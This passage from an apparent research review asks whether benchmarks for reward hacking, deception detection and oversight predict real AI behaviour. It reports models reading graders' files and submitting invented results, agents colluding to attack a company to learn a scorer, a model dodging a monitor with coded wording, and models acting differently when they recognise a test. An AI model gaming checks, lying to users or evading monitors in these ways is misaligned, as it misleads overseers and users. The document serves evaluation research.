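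Independent tests did not support the claim, because the defence had been masking its gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and measured 62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They then replaced its unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting pictures on the real defence. By also using more search steps and averaging over the defence's random choices, they reduced its robust accuracy to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fell from 48% to 14%. They used only 100 pictures from each collection, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

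The evaluators had also made a mistake. The attack in their first report ran in stages and reset the perturbation budget at each one, so the final image could differ from the original by ten times the permitted amount. Fort found the bug, and the lower figures come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

This result counts against the defence more than against the analogy, since vision could still be a small version of alignment even if this attempt to solve it failed. But choosing a naturally occurring problem doesn't remove the need for adaptive evaluation. Adversarial examples come with an unusually clear benchmark, and both a standard attack and the cat-like pictures were still misleading. Researchers also have to judge whether errors in vision and errors in learning human values come from the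 same process, and someone who doubts that a planted flaw represents a real one can reasonably doubt that they do.

### Work whose value appears later

Benchmark results can also affect which research survives. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later proves important for another, as when some jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can be reused like this only if someone keeps them alive in the meantime. When reviewers mainly reward benchmark results, fewer such ideas survive, a loss Lotfi and colleagues call an exaptation tax.

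One of Lotfi and colleagues' examples is backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter of a neural network affects its error. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors that didn't mention neural networks, so no one could have set up a neural network benchmark that rewarded it. This is close to Ngo's argument, but they add a reason why alignment should be worse off than other AI research. People have to decide together what counts as "aligned" or "safe", whereas whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact. Decades of experience suggest that better scores on capability benchmarks go with real progress, but no one has established the same for alignment benchmarks.

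This criticism only partly applies to AuditBench, because its builders know which behaviour they planted, but it still applies when someone treats finding planted behaviours as progress on finding real ones. Lotfi and colleagues accept that alignment needs metrics, but object to using them as the main way to select research before anyone has validated them. They suggest that conferences rank papers by several standards and accept the best under each, so that a new idea with poor benchmark results could still get in. They also favour time-limited protection for exploratory work and some random selection among papers of nearly equal quality.

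They respond to the objection that the tax might be impossible to disprove because nobody can observe the innovations a field has lost. They compare their argument to the case for protecting biodiversity, where no one knows which extinct species would have proved essential. The comparison justifies some variety but doesn't show how much. Their historical examples are all ideas that survived, so they can't show how many others were abandoned because of benchmarks, or how many of those deserved to be.

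Automating alignment research makes this dispute more important. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes A3, an agent that corrects safety failures in language models with little human involvement. Automated researchers like this need a score to work towards, and they can try far more ideas than a person could. They could make rapid progress on auditing if the metric is good, but a bad metric could lead them to quickly produce tools that detect little besides the traces of a test model's training.

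## Whether planted shortcuts predict real reward hacking

Builders of an auditing benchmark train the bad behaviour into a model, whereas builders of a reward hacking benchmark only need to give the model an opportunity to cheat. The model's response then comes from its ordinary training, without the traces and damage that make model organisms unrealistic. Scoring is also simpler, because a program can record whether the model opened a file that gives away the answer. Reward hacking is therefore the alignment problem closest to having a clean benchmark, but a low rate of cheating in the test means a low risk only if the opportunities to cheat resemble those in real work.

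### From a shortcut to a score

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a test from an existing task. One of its tasks is Wordle, in which the player has a limited number of guesses to find a hidden word.

1. The model plays the game by typing commands, and can also explore a simulated file system.
2. The designers hide a file containing the answer in that file system. The model can win without opening it.
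3. A program checks every command. If the model opens the file, the program records a hack.
4. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model triggers at least one planted hack.

Roth and his co-authors define each planted hack as a function of what the model has seen and what it does next:

h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise

They call the collection of these functions the hack set. It serves the same purpose as the perturbation budget, because it replaces a vague idea with a rule that a program can check. Two laboratories that use the same hack set and tasks are measuring the same behaviour.

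However, the budget limits what an attacker may do, while the hack set limits only what the program can notice. A model might exploit a flaw that the designers overlooked, and the program would record an honest run. If every recorded hack is a real one, then:

measured hack rate ≤ true hack rate

A weak test makes a model look better than it is, whether the test measures robust accuracy or hack rate. Outsiders could correct a robust accuracy score by running a stronger search within the same budget, but correcting a hack rate requires someone to think of a new kind of hack.

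### Scores near zero

The standard set-up of Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark copies common practice in public benchmarks, where a model can often read the grader's files, and Thaman planted no extra weaknesses. The tasks are multi-step jobs such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script would never load the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

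The 13 models had exploit rates between 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 13.9%, for R1-Zero. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and the same initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and the gap between the two models was between 11 and 16 percentage points in all four families of tasks. One would expect this gap if training on scores teaches a model to pursue high scores, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

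The two Claude models' scores of 0% also don't rule out exploits. Given the number of runs in the benchmark, their true exploit rate could have been as high as about 1.3%. At that rate, a million runs in deployment would produce about 13,000 exploits.

Thaman then made the tasks harder, for example by adding data or tightening the time limit, while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. Taken separately, the increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance. But if each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, and the results were independent, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,000 tries. Independence is doubtful because every model faced the same tasks. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in games. Most of their five models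 hacked more when Wordle allowed fewer guesses or a puzzle had more pieces to move.

A near-zero score on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones. Falling scores are also hard to interpret. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less than its earlier ones. The paper cautions that models may be hacking as often as before, but on harder problems than a fixed benchmark contains.

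### A shortcut in the data

The highest rates come from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the shortcut in the data itself. AI agents received tables of numbers and had to predict one column as accurately as possible. They could check their accuracy on a public test set, but not on a second, hidden test set where the shortcut didn't work.

One of the three tasks can be pictured as predicting readings from many devices. Each reading y follows a formula:

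y = (signal from the measured features) + (fixed offset of the device) + noise

The signal accounts for about 40% of the variation in y, the offsets for another 40% and noise for the rest. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent that looks up each device's past readings can explain nearly 80% of the variation, compared with about 40% for an agent that learns only the signal. The hidden test set contains only new devices, which makes the lookup useless. In another task, the public test set contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, coin flips determine the column to be predicted, so an honest agent should report that it found no pattern.

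Two language models judged whether each final solution was a reward hack, and 57.1% of their judgments were yes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. All but one of the other agents exceeded 50%. In half the runs, the prompt also warned agents not to rely on leaked information, duplicates or repeated devices. The average rate was only 6.2 points lower with the warning, at 54.0% compared with 60.2%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though that could be chance. The warning also made some agents more candid about shortcuts they still used. Among cases where an agent hacked both with and without the warning, the share of reports that questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

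It is debatable whether all of this was reward hacking, because Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count a solution even if the agent reached it through ordinary optimization of a flawed measure. Without the warning, an agent that used the device labels was following its instructions and a common modelling practice. If next month's readings came from the same devices, the lookup would be a good idea. The 54.0% is better evidence of misbehaviour, because those agents' instructions explicitly ruled out the shortcut.

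Kimi's score is low because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, which gave it fewer chances to cheat. In the other 79 runs, its hack rate was 46.8%.

The choice of tasks also affected the results. Prasad and colleagues first tried an existing system in which agents run AI experiments on their own, and saw no clear cheating, even when they put the agents under pressure. They thought agents doing open-ended research always had another honest adjustment to try, so they moved to smaller problems. These early trials were few, but they suggest that the 57.1% hacking rate comes from tasks that are unusually likely to elicit hacking.

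### Comparing the scores

The 13.9% and the 57.1% measure different things. The Reward Hacking Benchmark records a hack when a model reads the grader's private files, whether or not this affects the answer. BaitBench instructed its judges to excuse an agent that looked at forbidden labels while exploring if its final solution didn't depend on them. But it counts looking up a device's earlier readings as a hack, even though this opens no forbidden file. The incentives also differ, because an honest model can get full marks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, while the shortcut in BaitBench's two prediction tasks beats any honest method. The two studies also have no models in common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided comparing numbers between papers whose methods differed in ways that changed the quantity being estimated.

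Two benchmarks with different scales could still rank models in the same order. Four models have results on both BaitBench and the set of games that Roth and colleagues built, which allows a rough check. The table gives each model's hack rate.

| Model | Games: opened the hidden answer | Games: exploited a planted bug | Games: average over four kinds of hack | BaitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 50.0% |
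| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 62.2% |

The two benchmarks agree about which model hacks more in three of the six possible pairs of the four models, which is no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the second-lowest average in the games but the highest rate of the four in BaitBench. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and each figure for the planted bug comes from only 25 runs. But Roth and colleagues, who studied 12 models across the four kinds of hack, also concluded that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

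This matters because the overall rate in real use depends on which opportunities arise. If hacks are rare enough that two seldom occur in the same task, then roughly:

hack rate in use = sum over all kinds of hack of (how often the opportunity arises × how often the model takes it)

A planted-shortcut test estimates how often a model uses a few kinds of hack when it has the opportunity. It can't show how often those opportunities arise in real use, because the designers supply one every time. Suppose that 10% of an office's tasks come with the answer in an open file and 1% contain an exploitable bug. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would hack 0.28% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80%. If the two percentages were swapped, GPT-5.4 would hack 2.8% and Gemini 0.87%. Which model is safer therefore depends on how often each kind of opportunity arises.

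### Gaming a test for gaming

Ordinary agent benchmarks contain many such opportunities by accident. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated system that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them.

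BenchJack is the closest equivalent to gradient ascent for reward hacking, since it searches for exploits without needing a new human idea each time. But it measures which exploits a benchmark allows, and a model under test may not find the same flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a separate audit in which three leading models tried to cheat without seeing the grading code. They succeeded on 22% of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. BenchJack could exploit nearly all of Terminal-Bench. The two audits used different systems, but part of the gap probably comes from what the attackers knew, which a threat model has to specify.

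As with adversarial examples, repairs stopped known attacks better than new ones. After one round of patches, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues ran it again on the repaired benchmarks, it found many new exploits, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four had sounder designs, with better separation between the agent and its grader. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. On the other benchmarks, small patches couldn't fix the basic design. Even a share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and another search might find some.

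A reward hacking benchmark is also a program with a score, so people and models can game it in similar ways. The easiest way is to remove opportunities to exploit the environment. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked intermediate steps, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in task success. This is a good way to protect a real system, but it didn't change the models. A developer who reported only the lower rate would be attributing an improvement in the environment to the model.

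Developers could also train a model to avoid the hacks on the list. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds of planted shortcut, a hidden solution and readable tests, to a newer version of the same 89-task suite. The modified tasks are public, so a model could learn to avoid those two shortcuts and score well even if it exploited other weaknesses, like those auditors found in the earlier version. It might also learn to recognize planted shortcuts as a test. Keeping some tasks secret only partly helps, because the model would still score well on secret tasks with the same kinds of shortcut.

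A fairer test would leave whole kinds of hack out of training, as Gilmer and colleagues suggested for changes to images. If training a model not to use hidden answer files also made it less likely to invent results, it would have learned something more general than avoiding the hacks on the benchmark's list. If only the listed hacks became rarer, the score would have improved for the same reason that many defences did well against the attack their designers had chosen.

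*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident that year in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, which fits the finding that hacking rises with difficulty. But a test of one agent with a short list of shortcuts couldn't have measured hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat.

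### What a successful prediction would look like

To find out whether a score predicts behaviour in use, researchers would have to make a forecast before a model's release and check it afterwards. OpenAI has done this with a different kind of test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the final reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and these counts were the forecast. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

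Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would get much of the pattern right, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, where it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

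The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, particularly in how tools behave. Their forecast was this far off even with real conversations and a copy of the real product, so we can't assume that tests built on word games or synthetic tables will predict more accurately.

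At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a test with a few hundred ordinary conversations would probably contain none. Researchers plant shortcuts to make the behaviour common enough to study, which would be worth doing if the results also held in ordinary conversations.

Researchers could test whether planted shortcuts predict real reward hacking by scoring a dozen models on a planted-shortcut benchmark, publishing a forecast of how often each will hack in its users' work, and then counting hacks in a random sample of that work. The benchmark would pass if it predicted which models hacked more, and which had improved, more accurately than assuming that each new model behaves like the one before it. People who hadn't seen the forecasts should do at least some of the counting by hand. An automatic grader that used the benchmark's list of hacks would miss the same exploits in the benchmark and in users'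 work, and the forecast could look accurate because neither count included them.

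## Whether deception can be labelled well enough to score

A program can record that a model opened a hidden answer file, but labelling a false statement as deception requires knowing why the model made it, which a transcript doesn't show. Researchers testing a deception detector therefore lack ready-made labels like CIFAR-10's. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has examples they can label with enough confidence, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

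### Why strategic deception is hard to find

A chatbot that flatters its users also misleads them, but developers can measure flattery in its replies and train against it without deciding what the chatbot intended. Smith and colleagues single out strategic deception because these ordinary methods may fail on it. A model that understands how developers test it could behave well in the tests and deceive people afterwards.

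Much deceptive behaviour falls between camouflage, like a stick insect's, and a deliberate bluff, like a poker player's. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner forms a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking openly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it probably isn't responding to what the owner believes.

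The same doubt arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is the more likely explanation, because the training task was so narrow, but say settling the question would take a proper investigation.

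Chatbots have seldom deceived anyone by default, so researchers usually place them in a story that encourages deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a story in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether classified documents that may have been stolen are safe. When Smith and colleagues tried it, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it wrote the answer as a scene, with descriptions of its own posture and voice. Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor speaking a false line, without trying to fool anyone.

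Smith and colleagues then asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often attributed the MASK prompts to an AI safety researcher when asked who had probably written them. Asking may itself have raised the doubt, so this is only suggestive evidence about what a model assumes when nobody asks.

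A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, even though Gemini gives a different answer in other conversations.

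### One false statement under three labels

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety" to show how one false claim can have different causes. To see how this affects a detector's score, suppose a test set contains 50 true statements and 50 copies of the supplement claim. The model produced 10 of the copies because it had learned the wrong facts, 30 while playing a salesman in a story, and 10 to keep a customer, even though it had learned the right facts.

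Detector A flags only the 30 role-plays and the 10 lies. Detector B flags only the role-plays, perhaps because it reacts to signs of fiction.

| What researchers label as deceptive | A catches | A's false alarms | B catches | B's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every false statement | 80% | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0 of 30 |
| Lies and role-play | 100% | 0 of 40 | 75% | 0 of 30 |
| Lies only | 100% | 30 of 40 | 0% | 30 of 30 |

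Detector A flags the same statements in every row, but it scores perfectly in the second row, while most of its flags count as false alarms in the third. Detector B scores fairly well in the second row even though it misses every lie. Smith and colleagues suspect that some existing tests contain no real lies. If this set had contained none, B would have scored 100% in the second row.

### Five workarounds

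Smith and colleagues considered five ways to avoid the labelling problem. They think each is worth pursuing but that none is enough.

Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic lies. But researchers would still have to establish what the model knows, and it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood.

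Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, few people would dispute labelling its answer deceptive. However, this method labels a deceptive answer honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so a detector could get a perfect score by spotting only the written plans. More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn that writing down a plan to deceive gets them caught.

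Researchers could also train a model to hold a known false belief or to lie about a known fact, as builders of test models with hidden flaws do. They would then face the original problem again, because they would have to check whether the training had produced a belief or only a habit of giving certain answers. If they also train the model not to confess, they can no longer find out by questioning it.

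Examples from real use avoid the artificial stories, but they usually have more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in real use at all. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they argue that nobody can find out without the missing labelled examples of strategic deception.

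### Separating honesty from accuracy

MASK deals with one part of the problem, the difference between a lie and an error. Earlier benchmarks often treated correct answers as honest ones, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues instead compare what a model says with what it believes.

1. They start with a proposition whose answer they know, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%.
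2. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. They give the model a pressure prompt, which is a situation with a reason to say something else, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.
4. A second language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares them.

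If B is the belief, S the statement made under pressure and T the truth, then:

lie: S ≠ B

inaccuracy: B ≠ T

honesty score = 1 − (share of examples in which the model lies)

A model that writes 4% in the press statement is honest but inaccurate if it believes that figure, and has lied if it gives the correct figure, 11.4%, when asked neutrally.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, keeping 500 of them private to check whether developers later train on the public ones. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the drop in honesty scores may come from the scoring, because small models more often gave inconsistent answers to the neutral questions,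 and a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying.

The honesty score also does not penalize evasion, so a model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%. Ren and colleagues therefore report separately how often each model stated its belief openly, and none of the leading models did so in more than 46% of cases.

Two checks partly support the labels. On 150 examples, the automatic result matched the result from hand-assigned labels 86.4% of the time. If the hand labels are right, a perfect lie detector would be marked wrong about one time in seven. Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the statement as false, but it doesn't help separate lying from role-play, because an actor would also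 admit afterwards that the line was false.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement meant to make someone believe it, but they don't test for that intention. They build it into the situation by choosing cases where the text could plausibly mislead a reader. They also don't measure belief in every example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the group that includes the secret agent has no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts. MASK also leaves out deception by omission, so a press statement that avoided the poverty rate would not count as a lie, however misleading it was.

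MASK was designed to estimate how readily a model contradicts itself under pressure. These gaps matter more when people instead use its individual labels to score a deception detector, as Smith and colleagues report that other researchers have done.

### What deception benchmarks cover

Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks by what they test and whom the deception would mislead.

| Coverage | Share of the 50 benchmarks |
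|---|---|
| Saying something false | 100% |
| Leaving out something relevant | 18% |
| Saying something true but misleading | 6% |
| Misleading users | 76% |
| Misleading people who evaluate the model | 16% |
| Misleading developers or the training process | 6% |

The three benchmarks that include misleading truths do so only in passing. False statements are the easiest to score because researchers can compare them with a known answer. To score an omission, they must decide what the model should have mentioned, and to score a misleading truth, they must judge what a reader would infer from it. A model trying to avoid detection would have good reason to prefer these neglected kinds of deception. Developers who train against existing benchmarks could therefore reduce false statements while leaving the model just as prone to mislead.

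The benchmarks also concentrate on claims about the outside world, which 42% of them test, while few cover invented sources or a model's claims about its own abilities. 58% concern what Shi and colleagues call behavioural deception, where training has produced misleading output but there is no evidence that the model chose it to serve a goal. They count MASK among the strategic benchmarks, but Smith and colleagues doubt that its examples reliably involve strategic deception. The survey's count of benchmarks for strategic deception therefore depends on a disputed label.

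Shi and colleagues recommend adding two more versions of a factual test, one to check what the model leaves out and another to check how it frames the facts. They also recommend varying whether deception would benefit the model. If the model makes a false claim equally often with and without a benefit, a goal is a poor explanation for the claim.

### A perfect score for a lie detector

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a signal inside language models that separated lies from truthful answers perfectly in most of the tests. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Nyoma stacks these lists into a matrix and measures how much of it remains after removing the eight strongest patterns, where each pattern's strength is called its singular value.

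residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) ÷ (sum of all singular values)

Nyoma hypothesizes that a model stating a falsehood while knowing the truth is in conflict, which leaves more structure over and raises the residual rank. To separate conflict from simply being wrong, Nyoma trained two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One learned to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the other learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the first copy's residual rank was more than twice the second's.

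This control is flawed because only the deceptive prompts contained the trigger, and longer text tends to raise the residual rank. In the smaller GPT-2, the two conditions without a trigger scored almost the same, 0.076 for honest answers and 0.077 for the copy that had learned only wrong ones, while the condition with a trigger scored 0.165. The result fits Nyoma's hypothesis, but the trigger's extra tokens could also explain some or all of it.

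Nyoma then tested three ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For all 92 facts tested, the models had a higher residual rank when told to treat a false fact as true in a story than when answering honestly. In a bluffing game, two models invented their own lies, and the measure detected all 35. It still did so when Nyoma told the models to sound natural so that the user would never suspect.

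That last test isn't an adaptive evaluation. An instruction to sound natural affects the words a reader sees, but there is little reason to expect it to lower a number computed from the model's internal states. Nobody told the models how the detector worked or trained them to evade it. Nyoma acknowledges this and suggests training a model with a penalty for a high residual rank, which would resemble the attacks that exposed gradient masking. Until someone tries that, the concealment result shows only that the detector survived an attack that wasn't designed to defeat it.

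The perfect scores also come from an unusually easy task. Nyoma compares an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question and labels the one with the higher residual rank as the lie. A detector in use would get a single answer, usually an honest one. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught every lie and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would raise about ten false alarms for each lie. When Nyoma dropped the pairing on the smallest chat model, sincere errors also had a higher average residual rank than honest answers.

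The two prompts differ in more than honesty, since one sets up a story or a bluff. In one experiment, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:" until the lengths matched, and the measure still got all 20 facts right. This largely rules out length as the explanation for that model, but the wording of the story could still explain the result. The bluffing game has a better control because its honest version is also a game, in which the model helps a teammate.

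A further test used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. Researchers often evaluate such classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One probe trained on Qwen and applied to Phi-3, a model from another developer, had an AUROC of 0.96. When Nyoma matched the prompt lengths, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, meaning the probe gave the truthful answer the higher score in almost every pair. Nyoma reports this result but does not explain it.

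*Rift* is therefore evidence that, in small models answering simple factual questions, a prompt that calls for a falsehood leaves a different internal trace from one that calls for the truth, and that asking the model to hide the lie doesn't remove the trace. The experiments don't establish that the trace comes from an intention to deceive, or that it would persist in a model trained to suppress it.

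In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had much less success with a different internal signal. They placed 38 models in a game where a player with a secret role gains by lying about it, and every model lied at least once, though some had only a few trials. Internal features that an automatic system had labelled as related to deception were rarely active during the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the labels are unreliable. But if the models were only playing along with a game, a feature that tracks deception should have stayed inactive. Without agreement on whether lying in the game counts as deception, researchers can't tell whether the detector failed.

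### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The wording of a test can reveal its purpose to a language model, which may then answer differently. Image classifier benchmarks never had this problem, because a classifier gives a picture the same label whether it comes from a test set or a customer.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the models were asked directly. This limit assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. If a deception score has to be corrected for models' awareness of being tested,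 the correction would therefore rely on answers that a deceptive model could distort.

Some of this apparent awareness is only sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell tests from real use, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. When prompts in both settings mixed test-like and casual formats, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to roughly chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes of models' internals also separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined.

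Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Suppose a model lies in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, it will lie in 5.6% of test cases and 18.2% of real ones. If the 2% and 20% were reversed, it would lie in 16.4% of test cases and 3.8% of real ones.

The error can go in either direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models did on a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. All six did worse on the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They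 succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

Much of this awareness of being tested may not appear in models' written reasoning. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Recognizing a test can affect whether a reply should be labelled deceptive, as well as how the model behaves. A model that knows the President in the story is fictional has nobody to deceive, so the same false reply could be a lie from a model that believes the story and role-play from one that doesn't.

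### Evidence that would justify trust

Smith and colleagues suggest varying a model's situation and checking whether its statements change with what it should believe and what it has to gain. They also think agents are more promising than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

One such experiment could use a software agent that has accidentally deleted a customer's file and must report on its work. Researchers would vary whether the agent has seen that the file is gone, whether the person reading the report can already see the deletion, and whether the agent would lose the task by admitting it. If the agent claims that the file is intact mainly when it has seen the deletion, the reader can't see it, and admitting it would mean losing the task, that would be much stronger evidence of strategic deception than a false line in a spy story. If it makes the same claim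 to a reader who is looking at the deletion log, the behaviour is closer to the dog's whining. If the agent denies the loss and then quietly restores the file from a backup, that would be further evidence that it knew the file was gone.

A detector's score on such cases would be worth trusting if the detector also didn't flag an agent that made the same false claim by mistake or in what was clearly a story. Another team should then train agents to keep deceiving while evading the detector, and report how many the detector still catches. The researchers would have to repeat the labelling for each new model, because Smith and colleagues found that an environment designed for one model can produce quite different behaviour in another. They would also need to compare the results with those from real use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

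Nobody has assembled evidence of this kind, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers would need it before taking a step as costly as pausing a model's deployment based on a detector's output. In the meantime, they suggest choosing specific behaviours that current models already show. Infobae reports that OpenAI's automated audits caught models fabricating records without telling the user. An auditor can check whether a record is false and whether the user was told, and so can label this behaviour reliably even while researchers disagree about the model's intent.

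## Whether today's weak judges can stand in for future overseers

Oversight researchers can test judges on questions with known answers, which avoids the labelling problem that holds back work on deception. But the superhuman systems they worry about don't exist yet, so their experiments need a substitute for the gap in ability between overseer and system.

### Two substitutes for a superhuman system

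One way to weaken a judge is to withhold information. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two models argue about a short story that the judge can't read, except for the quotations they choose to reveal. As in real oversight, the judge depends on evidence selected by parties who want to win. But this judge could have answered the question by reading the story, whereas someone overseeing a far more capable system might see all the evidence and still not understand it. A second debater may also help just by supplying more quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

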